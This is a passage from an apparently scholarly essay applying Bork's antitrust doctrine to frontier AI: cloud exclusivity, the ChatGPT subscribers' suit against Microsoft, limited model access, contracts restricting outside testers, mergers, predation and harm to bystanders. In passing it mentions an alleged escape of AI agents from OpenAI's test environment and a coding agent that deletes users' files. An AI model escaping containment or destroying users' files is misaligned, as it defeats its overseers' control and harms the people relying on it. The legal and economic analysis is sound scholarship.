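The Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *Leegin* (2007). Leegin, which made leather accessories, refused to supply shops that sold below its recommended prices, and it cut off a shop called Kay's Kloset for discounting Leegin's goods by 20%. Agreements on minimum resale prices had been illegal per se since a 1911 decision. The Court cited Bork, overruled that decision five to four, and applied the rule of reason, because minimum prices can lead shops to compete on service instead of price. Justice Breyer dissented, citing an estimate that minimum resale prices had raised prices for shoppers by 19% to 27%.

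The majority did not go as far as Bork. It told judges to be more suspicious if many manufacturers in a market use minimum prices, if retailers asked for them, or if the company behind them has market power.

*American Express* (2018) then made vertical restraints harder to challenge. The Court accepted the company's argument that when a shop steers a customer to a cheaper card, the customer becomes less confident that other shops will welcome their original card. The Court also required proof of harm to shops and cardholders together, but this requirement covers only platforms that must sell to both sides at the same moment. A cloud marketplace that matches developers with customers might qualify, but a cloud provider that rents servers to a developer would not, so an exclusive contract for those servers should be somewhat easier to challenge.

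### Raising rivals' costs

Thomas Krattenmaker and Steven Salop published the main reply to Bork in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1986. They argued that a company may pay a supplier to turn away its rivals, or to serve them on worse terms, because it can charge more once their costs rise. They wanted courts to ask whether an exclusive contract substantially raises rivals' costs and, if so, whether it gives the company power to raise its own price.

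One of their examples was Alcoa, the aluminium producer, which in the early twentieth century got power companies to promise not to supply electricity to any other aluminium maker. Alcoa was not buying electricity under these promises, so the promises could hardly have improved its supply. Computing capacity is about as important to an AI developer as electricity was to Alcoa's would-be competitors.

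Bork's argument does not cover this case, because the contract itself creates the monopoly profit. Suppose two developers each have unit costs of 40. Competition holds the price at 40, and neither makes a profit. One of them then signs an exclusive contract for the cheapest computing capacity, which raises the other's unit cost to 55. The first developer can now charge just under 55, sell about 45 units and earn about 675, while buyers lose about 788. It can offer the cloud provider part of the 675, and the provider will probably accept if it was earning little from the other developer. The other developer could also bid for the contract, but buyers would lose the same amount whichever developer won.

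The theory fails if similar capacity is easy to find elsewhere, because the excluded developer's costs would then barely rise. It is also easy to overuse, because any company that buys a lot of something scarce raises its rivals' costs a little. Bork would have said that judges cannot reliably tell which of these purchases do more harm than good.

### Partnerships between cloud providers and developers

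The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the best official account of exclusive cloud deals. It examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the developers, which had promised to spend a large part of it on their partners' cloud services. In some cases the cloud company also got exclusive or preferential treatment. The report quotes an employee of one cloud company who complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding a disproportionate share of scarce chips.

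That is some evidence of the scarcity that Krattenmaker and Salop's argument depends on. The partnerships may also have been efficient, since a cloud company is more willing to build expensive data centres if a large customer has promised to use them. Anthropic had two cloud partners, so these deals did not always tie a developer to one supplier.

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the facts but told readers to skip the chapter on possible harms or read it "with tremendous skepticism." He thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry. Bork would probably have agreed. But Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman days later, also wanted the agency to make sure that large technology companies did not control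 AI developers to weaken a competitive threat. Bork's approach to vertical agreements gives the agency little basis for doing that.

### The ChatGPT subscribers' suit against Microsoft

In October 2025, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California over a clause that required OpenAI to buy computing capacity only from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. According to their law firm Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), Microsoft used the clause to keep ChatGPT short of capacity while it prepared its own chatbot, Copilot. OpenAI delayed GPT-4.5 and at first offered it only to people paying $200 a month. It also limited how many images users could create. Each time, its chief executive blamed a chip shortage. In June 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI buy capacity from Google, and OpenAI cut the price it charged software developers by about 80%.

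The subscribers call this a natural experiment, but it is poorly controlled. They themselves say that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had started a price war a few months earlier. Those who stayed with ChatGPT also paid about $20 a month before and after June, so they must argue that they had been getting too little for their money, much as the plaintiffs in *Buist* do.

Microsoft's motive is also unclear, because it was entitled to a share of OpenAI's revenue and lost money whenever OpenAI lost a customer for lack of chips. The subscribers infer that Microsoft must have been protecting Copilot. Bork would have inferred that Microsoft was short of chips, since a company does not restrict a business it profits from. The complaint gives two estimates of market share, one with ChatGPT at 60% and Copilot at 14%, and the other with ChatGPT at 83% and Copilot at 5%, so Microsoft had a lot to lose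 by restricting OpenAI. It might still have accepted a loss for a few years in exchange for a stronger position later.

Much of the argument in court was about whether the agreement was vertical. The subscribers called it horizontal, and illegal per se, because Copilot competes with ChatGPT. TechRadar's *A secret agreement* reports that Microsoft responded at a hearing in April 2026 that the contract concerned cloud services and that OpenAI alone decided what to charge subscribers. Miller (2026), in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*, adds that Microsoft called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative. Law360 reported that the judge dismissed the antitrust claim in September.

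If courts accept Microsoft's argument that subscribers are too far removed from a cloud contract to sue over it, a rival developer or cloud provider might still be able to sue. If they accept its argument that a supply contract is vertical even when the supplier also competes with its customer, most exclusive cloud deals are fairly safe, because all three of the large cloud companies build their own models.

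Bork's rule is hard to apply to a supplier that is also a competitor. If a judge treats Microsoft only as a supplier, the exclusivity clause is lawful. If the judge treats it as OpenAI's competitor, the clause might still be ancillary, since the two companies really were building something together and exclusivity gave Microsoft a reason to invest in it. But ChatGPT's market share was far too large for that alone to make the clause harmless, so the judge would have to weigh the investment against the lost output.

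The companies had already loosened their agreement by the time of the ruling. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it could sell its products through any cloud provider, though they would still normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would still run until 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them. This supports Bork's view that companies have to pay for exclusivity, but it does not show that customers were unharmed, because they took no part in the bargain.

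Competitors may do better than customers as plaintiffs in such cases. In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas for building ChatGPT exclusively into iPhone features. According to a report on LexisNexis, the judge declined to rule on the merits and would look at the disputed facts later. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that Apple has since settled on confidential terms, and the case against OpenAI continues. The claim resembles Krattenmaker and Salop's theory, because a chatbot that Apple leaves out has to spend more to reach the same people.

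### Project Glasswing

Developers sometimes limit a model to selected customers for safety reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly, because attackers could have used it to do great damage. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to more than 40 companies that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, on condition that they use the model only to find and fix security flaws.

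Singh, who wrote the ProMarket essay on the project, objects that Google can secure its browser while smaller competitors cannot, and that the security company CrowdStrike gains an advantage over firms outside the group. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not in the group, and it was unclear how Anthropic had chosen the members. Singh also suspects that developers sometimes exaggerate a model's dangers. OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but no large-scale harm followed when it released the model.

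Singh's charge that the members are a coalition illegally refusing to deal with outsiders depends on an agreement between competitors. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule on group boycotts to a single buyer's decision to switch suppliers. Anthropic appears to have chosen its own customers, as companies are usually free to do. The charge would be much stronger if Google, which also develops frontier models, had agreed with Anthropic to keep OpenAI out, or if members could veto new applicants.

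Members also share security information and methods with each other. This sharing is horizontal because many of them compete, but it should be lawful under Bork's rule for the same reason as incident reports, provided they share details of flaws and not business plans.

The members' head start was fairly short. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, introduced a model of the same class for general use. But its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which may have made the new model less useful for the security work members had been doing for two months. Bork's rule leaves the choice of members to Anthropic, regardless of whether a larger group would have made the internet safer by letting more companies repair their software, or less safe by giving attackers more chances to get hold of the model.

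### Contracts that limit outside testers

A contract between a developer and a tester can reduce safety without changing any price. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement. METR disclosed that its public report, unlike the other reports on its website, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR published its findings, but readers cannot know what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

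Researchers without special access have to follow the same terms as other users. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use forbade users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations," and Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited jailbreaking without the company's authorization. Safety testers spend much of their time looking for ways around such safeguards. In September 2024 OpenAI sent warnings to users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One of them, who managed an AI bug bounty programme at Mozilla, complained that the warning got in the way of his safety research. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued the same year that the fear of losing an account discourages independent testing, and they asked developers to promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith.

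Bork's rule permits agreements that let a developer delay or block publication of an outside tester's results, because the developer and the tester do not compete. Some secrecy is useful, because early publication can help attackers, and without secrecy developers would show unreleased models to fewer testers. These are good reasons to delay publication, but not to let a developer suppress a bad result permanently.

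Price and output, the usual signs of harm to competition, can mislead when a contract keeps test results secret. Suppose demand for a model is *P* = 100 − *Q*, each unit costs 40 to supply, and competition keeps the price at 40, so buyers purchase 60 units. A tester finds a fault that makes every unit worth 20 less, but a contract prevents publication. If buyers had known about the fault, demand would have been *P* = 80 − *Q*, and they would have bought 40 units at the same price. The 20 extra units they buy cost them 200 more than those units are worth. Since the price has not changed and secrecy has raised sales by half, a judge looking for higher prices or lower output would find nothing wrong.

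Bork's definition of consumer welfare arguably includes this loss, since buyers did not get what they wanted, but none of his three prohibitions covers it. He might have expected the market to correct it, because buyers can distrust a developer that silences its testers. But they can do so only if they know about the contract, and METR's disclosure was voluntary.

Other laws may be more useful than antitrust. The company that sold McAfee antivirus software forbade customers to publish reviews without its consent, and in 2003 New York's attorney general obtained a court order against the clause because it was deceptive. In 2016 Congress voided any clause in a standard contract that stops individual customers from reviewing a product. Neither the order nor the statute would help a testing organization much if it had negotiated its own confidentiality agreement.

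Bork's rule would apply if the developers promised each other to refuse access to any tester who published a bad result. They would be agreeing not to compete on openness, which would be a naked restraint. Bork would allow each developer to write the same condition into its contracts independently, even though buyers would be just as badly informed.

### Hub-and-spoke agreements

Competitors can also reach a horizontal agreement through a set of vertical contracts. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, in which one company is the hub, its contracts with the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. The competitors are conspirators only if there is a rim. In *Interstate Circuit*, the cinema chain was the hub, and the Court found a rim because each film distributor knew that the others had received the same request.

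The best-known modern example is *United States v. Apple* (2015). As Apple prepared to sell e-books in 2010, Amazon was charging $9.99 for many bestsellers, which publishers thought was too little. Apple signed similar contracts with five of the six largest American publishers. Each publisher would set its own prices below certain caps, pay Apple a 30% commission, and match in Apple's shop any lower price charged elsewhere. The matching requirement would cost a publisher money unless it also took control of Amazon's prices, and no publisher acting alone could easily force Amazon to give that up. Apple told the publishers how many others were joining. Amazon gave in, and the price of the publishers' bestsellers rose by about 40%. A federal appeals court held that Apple had organized a price-fixing agreement among the publishers and was also liable for it.

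Similar contracts are not enough by themselves to show an agreement among the companies that sign them. In another 2015 case, guitar makers had all set minimum advertised prices under pressure from Guitar Center, the largest chain of music shops. The federal appeals court that covers California found no plausible agreement among the makers, because each had its own reason to please such an important customer. That decision binds the judge in *Buist*.

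Bork's rule treats these cases the same way. It allows the vertical agreements (the spokes) and prohibits an agreement among competitors (the rim) that fixes prices or limits output. For a contract with an AI auditor, a useful test is whether the developer would have signed it if none of its competitors had signed one. An inspection can be worth paying for even if competitors go without, because customers and insurers may want to see the result. A duty to stop work when a competitor's model fails makes sense for a developer only if its competitors accept the same duty, as they would in the shared-auditor version of coordinated pausing.

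| What the auditor's contracts provide | What connects the developers | Bork's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor inspects each model and reports only to its developer | Nothing | Lawful |
| The auditor publishes every developer's results | A common measure of safety | Lawful |
| The auditor tells each developer about faults in the others' models | An exchange of information | Lawful if the information is only technical |
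| No developer may release a model that the auditor has failed | A limit on output, if each signed because the others would | Illegal unless ancillary |
| One failed test stops work at every developer | A joint pause | Illegal unless ancillary |

Cloud providers could become hubs as well. One told the FTC that the information it received from its partner was a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure. The FTC's staff worried mainly that cloud companies would use such information to build competing models. A provider that serves several developers could also let each know how fast the others are expanding, and the developers might then slow down without speaking to each other.

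### The exclusive deal and the shared auditor

Bork's rule allows the exclusive deal among the sample agreements unless the companies intend it to destroy a rival. He later supported the government's case against Microsoft on roughly that ground. The sample covers two arrangements that probably deserve different treatment. If a developer sells its model through only one cloud provider, the other providers lose a popular product but can still offer competing models. If a cloud provider reserves scarce capacity for one developer, others may be unable to train a competing model. The danger is greatest when the contract covers capacity that the favoured developer does not use, as with Alcoa's electricity. A court applying the rule of reason could ask how much of the available capacity the contract covers and how long it lasts, but Bork would have dismissed the case before the court reached those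 questions.

The shared auditor is lawful under Bork's rule as long as it only inspects models. The developers' understanding that they will all use the same auditor does not limit what they sell, but it removes one kind of competition if it stops a developer from winning customers by hiring a stricter one. Each developer should therefore remain free to hire other auditors, and the contracts should forbid the shared auditor from passing one developer's plans to another. Bork's rule does not address the risk that an auditor with only four or five clients will be reluctant to fail one of them.

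## Mergers, predation and the exclusion of rivals

Two developers that may not lawfully agree to slow down could merge and slow down as one company. A developer could also try to drive a competitor out of business. Bork's rule prohibits mergers that leave fewer than three significant rivals, and it prohibits deliberate predation. Applying the merger limit mostly means counting rivals, but the count depends on how a judge defines the market.

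### How many frontier developers there are

Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in March 2026 that the United States was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs." According to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), he saw no concentration problem and pointed to how often one lab's model overtakes another's. Other counts differ, since the plaintiffs in *Buist* sued four companies and the Frontier Model Forum has six members, none of which is SpaceXAI.

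| Market | Competitors | What Bork's rule would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots, with ChatGPT at 60% | One large, several small | No merger involving ChatGPT, and others only up to about 20% |
| Frontier models, with five equal developers | Five | Two mergers, leaving three companies |
| All general-purpose models, including open-weight models somewhat behind the frontier | Many | Most mergers up to about 40% |

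The 60% figure comes from the subscribers' complaint against Microsoft, which also gives an estimate of 83%. If 83% is right, there may already be fewer than three significant competitors, in which case Bork's formula would not presume any merger lawful. Taken literally, the formula would count against a merger of two small companies seeking to challenge ChatGPT, even though the merger might help buyers.

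Hovenkamp and Shapiro suggest that when market shares change this much with the market definition, a court should ask which shares better reflect the merger's likely effects and how directly the merging companies compete. Anthropic and OpenAI compete very directly. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without their rivalry. OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, after it dismissed Altman. An OpenAI founder later described the talks in a deposition, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

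Open-weight developers' market share is the hardest to measure. A free model can hold down everyone's prices while earning its developer almost nothing, so share of revenue understates the developer's importance. But Amodei argues that open weights only shift power towards whoever has the most chips, roughly the frontier developers and perhaps their hardware suppliers.

### What fewer developers would do to prices and safety

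Suppose again that demand is *P* = 100 − *Q* and each unit costs 40 to supply. This time each developer chooses how much capacity to offer, taking the others' capacity as given (Cournot competition). With *n* equal developers, the price settles at 40 + 60/(*n* + 1). Suppose also that each developer spends 80 on training.

| Developers | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Total surplus after training costs |
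|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,350 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 | 1,012.5 | 1,447.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,440 |
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 450 | 1,270 |

Going from five developers to three reduces buyers' surplus by 237.5, but total surplus rises because two fewer companies pay for training. With these made-up numbers, three happens to be the best number of developers on Bork's test, but two would be slightly better if training cost 100 instead of 80. His threshold is therefore a rough guess for an industry with large fixed costs, and a judge who cared only about buyers would want more developers than Bork required.

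The calculation treats duplicate training as waste, which is only partly true. Developers try different methods, and each has to keep improving because the others might overtake it.

That pressure is also the main safety reason for having fewer developers. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, on which Askell and colleagues built, implies that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, as can hostility between teams. Felstead cites the finding on hostility in favour of collaboration. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race towards ever more powerful models. A merger of the two companies would end the contest between them.

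However, fewer developers means fewer outsiders with the skill to find a company's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic could not have tested each other's models in 2025 if they had been one company. Customers of a careless developer would also have fewer alternatives, and one undetected fault would affect more of them. Altman and Brockman's November post for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on AI capability, also credits competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power." And two surviving companies that distrust each other may race just as hard as five. Bork's rule considers only how many companies remain, although which ones merge probably matters more for safety.

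### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

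The promise may no longer mean much. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out in April 2026 how OpenAI would operate and did not mention it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June, and Altman did not say that the new principles replaced it. He did write that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds, but a company can collaborate in this way without stepping aside.

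OpenAI's promise not to compete is not an agreement until another developer accepts it. If OpenAI then transferred its researchers, models and computing contracts to that developer's project and closed its own, the deal would amount to a merger. The promise would be ancillary to it, like the bakery seller's promise not to open across the street. A judge would apply the merger rule, which allows the deal if there are five equal developers and prohibits it if OpenAI has 60% of the market.

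If OpenAI instead kept its business but stopped training new models and gave the other project some technical advice, the deal would look more like a cartel. In the bar exam case, the company that stayed out of Georgia helped the company that stayed in by licensing its materials and brand name to it for a share of the revenue, and the Supreme Court still condemned the agreement. So OpenAI would face less legal risk if it gave up its whole business than if it withdrew partway, even though a full merger removes more competition and is harder to reverse.

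### Selling below cost

A developer could also try to drive out competitors by selling at a loss. Suppose it charges 30 for something that costs it 40. Buyers want 70 units a year at that price, so it loses 700 a year if it serves them all. If its competitors leave after two years, it can charge 70 and earn 900 a year. Recovering its losses, which lawyers call recoupment, would then take almost 19 months of monopoly.

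Bork thought predatory pricing was rarely profitable, because the predator has to keep selling at a loss while its victims can cut back production and wait. Companies can easily return to an industry that is easy to leave. If a victim goes bankrupt, a new owner can buy its factories cheaply and start production again.

The Supreme Court was similarly sceptical in *Brooke Group* (1993). Liggett had introduced cheap generic cigarettes, and Brown & Williamson responded with its own generics and ever larger rebates. Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson was selling below cost to push the price of generics back up and protect its expensive brands. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial judge tripled and later threw out. The Supreme Court also ruled against Liggett. A plaintiff must now prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost, and that the seller had a reasonable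 prospect or a "dangerous probability" of recouping its losses. Brown & Williamson would have struggled to recoup its losses, because it bore them alone but would have had to share the benefit of higher prices with the other manufacturers.

Frontier developers can lose billions on training and still price above average variable cost, the benchmark many courts use to test for predatory pricing. For an AI model, that cost is mostly the computing needed to answer one more request. The scale of the losses can still look predatory. Altman concedes that it looks "weird" for OpenAI to buy huge amounts of computing capacity while its revenue is relatively small.

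Recoupment is harder to predict. If an open-weight developer goes bankrupt, other companies can keep offering its last model, so the predator can't raise prices very far until that model is out of date. But training a frontier model costs so much that a developer that leaves may never return, which weakens Bork's point about easy re-entry. Cheap subscriptions from a rival are unlikely to bankrupt Google, but a start-up with one product is more vulnerable. Bork would still have dismissed the start-up's predatory-pricing claim, as he would have dismissed any other.

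### Using the government against competitors

Bork worried about predation through government, which can take the form of burdensome regulations as well as baseless lawsuits. A company pays once to obtain such a regulation, and the government then enforces it.

Regulation can hurt small companies without singling them out. If complying with a safety rule costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million spends 20%. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that premature regulation can entrench incumbents who can afford to comply, the Dallas Express reported.

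Antitrust law mostly cannot stop companies from asking for such rules. In *Noerr*, a case about railroads that wanted laws to hurt trucking companies, the Supreme Court protected joint lobbying, partly because of the constitutional right to petition the government. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) is closer to the dispute over AI. Large coal companies and the miners' union had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to make companies selling coal to a federal power agency pay a minimum wage that small mines could hardly afford. The Court said that such lobbying is legal even if the companies intend to eliminate competition. Lawyers call the combined rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

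The exception is for shams, in which a company uses the process itself to harm a competitor and does not care about the result. In 1972 the Court let a case proceed against trucking companies that had allegedly opposed their competitors' licence applications regardless of merit. A developer that challenged every permit for a competitor's data centre might fall within this exception, but one that lobbies for a safety law because it wants the law passed does not, even if its reasons are selfish.

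Companies can use baseless antitrust suits to hinder competitors, just as they can use other baseless suits. Snyder and Kauper's *Misuse of the Antitrust Laws* describes an argument by Posner and others that companies may sue to stop a competitor's efficient merger, discourage its price cuts or run up its legal bills. Any private right to enforce Bork's rule would also carry this risk.

### The "moat-digging" charge

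In October 2026 the Trump administration accused the leading developers of "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. The remark was about their request for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, not about safety rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. FTC chairman Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

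Asking for both a law and an agreement is less suspicious than Ferguson suggests. A company that really wants everyone to slow down would accept either, and might well ask for both. But a company that wants less competition would ask for the same things, so one cannot infer the motive from the requests alone.

Before the October remark, Amodei had answered a similar charge from the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. His main example was SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic supported. He said it completely exempts companies below $500 million. He added that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would limit only the very best models and let others catch up, which would hurt the frontier developers' own business.

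This is a good answer for small start-ups, but it slightly overstates SB 53's exemption. The law puts some lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, on any developer that trains a large enough model, whatever its revenue. The exemption also does less for companies that might displace a leader, since they would probably pass $500 million in revenue before they did. By then they could afford to comply, because a $20 million cost would be 4% of their revenue.

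Amodei's point about pacing is harder to assess because the effect of a limit on competition changes over time. At first, a limit that binds only the leaders helps their rivals close the gap. Once the rivals reach the limit, they have to stop too, so none of them can overtake the leaders with a better model, and the leaders keep their existing customers and brands. The leaders also save money on training in the meantime. Whether buyers would be better or worse off depends on how often the limit rises.

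Open-weight developers have a separate complaint. Some rules impose duties that open-weight models cannot meet, such as monitoring users, and an exemption based on revenue does not protect a large company from them. The danger from these models may justify such a rule, but a judge applying Bork's idea of predation cannot weigh that danger. The judge must look instead at the purpose of the developer that lobbied for the rule, and the Constitution protects lobbying even when its purpose is bad.

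### Bork on Microsoft

Bork surprised many of his admirers in 1998 by supporting the antitrust case against Microsoft. Netscape, whose web browser competed with Microsoft's, had hired him, and critics accused him of changing his views for a client. He answered that he had always regarded deliberate exclusion as illegal. In his *New York Times* essay *What Antitrust Is All About*, he compared Microsoft to the newspaper in *Lorain Journal*.

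Microsoft supplied the operating system on more than 90% of personal computers. It feared that programmers would start writing software for Netscape's browser instead of for Windows, which would make it easier for customers to switch to another system. It therefore signed contracts that kept Netscape away from users. The internet provider AOL, for example, got a place on the Windows desktop and in return agreed to promote Microsoft's browser and supply other browsers to no more than 15% of its subscribers. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that such contracts were illegal.

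Bork's usual argument that a monopolist gains nothing from exclusivity did not fit these vertical contracts, because Microsoft was using them to protect its existing monopoly profit rather than to earn a second one from browsers. His list can therefore cover an exclusive contract meant to stop a competitor from growing, if the company has no believable efficiency reason for it.

Exclusive cloud deals might fail that test. A more unusual example is OpenAI's request that investors in its $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 not back Anthropic, xAI and several other competitors. Clark, in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*, thinks such a request reasonable, since investors used to avoid backing direct competitors. OpenAI could also say that it did not want investors passing on its plans. The request does not seem to have left Anthropic short of money, because Desmarais put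 its value at $800 billion by April 2026, about the same as OpenAI's. Under Bork's rule a failed attempt at predation may still be illegal, but the innocent explanation is at least as plausible here as predation.

Enforcers have described their concerns more broadly than Bork did. Godoy reported that Slater considered exclusionary behaviour that "forecloses access to key inputs and distribution channels" a legitimate subject for antitrust inquiry. Slater did not limit this to companies that intend to destroy a competitor.

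### A joint refusal to supply

The last sample agreement is a joint refusal to sell model access to a competitor, which lawyers call a group boycott. A realistic target would be a developer accused of copying the others' models by distillation. Each frontier developer may close such a customer's account on its own, but if they all promise each other to do so, the customer loses every supplier at once.

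The Supreme Court considered a very similar plan in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that also sold cheap copies of their designs. They sent inspectors into shops, heard appeals through their own tribunal and fined members who broke the rules. The Court upheld an order against them, saying that even if copying were illegal in every state, the designers could not band together to punish it. Since 1985, courts have mostly reserved the per se rule for boycotts by companies that have market power or control something competitors need, and a group of all the frontier developers probably has both.

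Bork's reasoning gives the developers a better defence than the designers had in 1941. A company that copies a model avoids much of the cost of developing it, much as Atlas's agents used Atlas's reputation for their own jobs. If copying is easy enough, developers will invest less, and buyers will eventually have worse models. A joint programme to detect copying would therefore produce something useful. But the promise to refuse service is ancillary only if the programme needs that promise. It probably doesn't, because a developer that has seen the technical evidence has good reason to close the account even if no other developer promises to do the same.

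The publicly known cooperation between AI developers falls well short of a boycott. Frontier Model Forum members share safety information but have been cautious about even discussing distillation. Enforcers are watching such cooperation. Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said in April that he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration," according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

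In the sample agreement, the developers cite the competitor's poor safety record as their reason for cutting it off. Bork's rule prohibits that agreement as a naked restraint, and also as predation if they mean to cripple the competitor. Their reason is also weaker than a complaint about copying, because cutting off a careless developer does not make its models safer and may deprive it of tools for testing them. The threat of being cut off might persuade it to take more care, but its competitors would be deciding how much care is enough. *Noerr* allows them to go to the government together instead, share their evidence and ask it to ban the sales.

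## Harm to people outside the market

Much of the damage an unsafe AI model can do falls on people who neither buy nor sell it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients are harmed, though they may never have dealt with the developer. Economists call this external harm. Because the patients are outside the market, their losses do not appear in consumer surplus or total surplus.

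Orbach argues that under every current reading of "consumer welfare," applying antitrust law can sometimes leave society worse off. A court therefore could not avoid this by switching from total surplus to consumer surplus.

### Buyers and bystanders

A safety fault that buyers understand is a fault in quality. If companies know that a coding agent sometimes deletes their files, they pay less for it or choose another, and surplus falls. An agreement not to fix such a fault would hurt buyers in the same way as the earlier agreement not to improve a product, which left them 550 worse off although the price stayed the same.

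Buyers who don't know about a fault keep paying as if the product were sound, as in the earlier example of a suppressed test result. This harm still falls on people in the market, so it would show up in the figures if the result were published.

Publication helps outsiders much less. A buyer who learns that a model readily helps people break into other companies' computers has little reason to pay less for it, and a buyer who wants to do that will pay more. Some faults hurt both buyers and outsiders. If a hospital's model leaks medical records, the hospital will pay less for it because of the fines and complaints it expects, but not because of any further harm to the patients.

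### Dropping a safeguard

In the earlier market, demand is *P* = 100 − *Q*, each unit costs 40 and competition holds the price at 40. Buyers take 60 units and surplus is 1,800. Suppose 5 of the 40 pays for a safeguard that stops the model from helping to harm people outside the market, and buyers place no value on the safeguard.

If the developers agree to drop the safeguard, the cost and the price fall to 35. Buyers take 65 units, and surplus rises to ½ × 65 × 65 = 2,112.5. This is a gain of 312.5 under both Bork's test and a consumer surplus test. But if each unit now does 10 of harm to outsiders, they lose 650, and society is 337.5 worse off. Dropping the safeguard leaves society worse off whenever the harm exceeds about 4.8 per unit.

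The same figures describe an agreement in the opposite direction. Suppose every developer has already dropped the safeguard to keep its price down, and they all promise each other to restore it. The price goes back up to 40, buyers lose 312.5 and outsiders gain 650. This agreement fails Bork's test, and his rule prohibits it as a naked restraint unless it serves some joint activity. (Whether a court could count the outsiders' gain in its favour is a separate question.)

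### A cartel that sells something harmful

Suppose that no safeguard exists and each unit causes external harm of *h*. Society's net gain is 1,800 − 60*h* under competition and 1,350 − 30*h* under a cartel that sells 30 units. The cartel is better for society once *h* exceeds 15. The last three rows of the table use a harm of 20 per unit.

| | Units sold | Total surplus | External harm | What is left for society |
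|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, safeguard kept | 60 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Competition, safeguard dropped | 65 | 2,112.5 | 650 | 1,462.5 |
| Competition, harm of 20 per unit | 60 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Cartel, harm of 20 per unit | 30 | 1,350 | 600 | 750 |
| Best output, harm of 20 per unit | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |

This is a poor argument for allowing cartels. The cartel would sell 30 units whether the harm was 0 or 50, and that is the right number only if the harm is 30. A tax of 20 on each unit would bring sales down to 40, and the government, rather than the sellers, would collect the 800. But without such a tax, a court that applies Bork's test will make society worse off by breaking up the cartel, and its figures will not show the loss.

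Sellers can also help outsiders for bad reasons. *The Three Types of Collusion* (Lande and Marvel, 2000) mentions the owners of steam-powered cotton mills in nineteenth-century Britain, who wanted limits on children's working hours. The limits hurt water-powered mills far more because their power supply was unreliable. The steam-mill owners were trying to weaken these competitors, but the limits also meant shorter hours for the children.

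### Harm that does not depend on sales

These calculations assume that someone can put a price on the harm, that the safeguard prevents all of it, and that harm rises in proportion to units sold. The last assumption is reasonable for car exhaust but often wrong for AI, because one customer among millions may cause most of a model's harm. A model can also do harm before anyone buys it, as in the alleged escape of agents from OpenAI's test environment.

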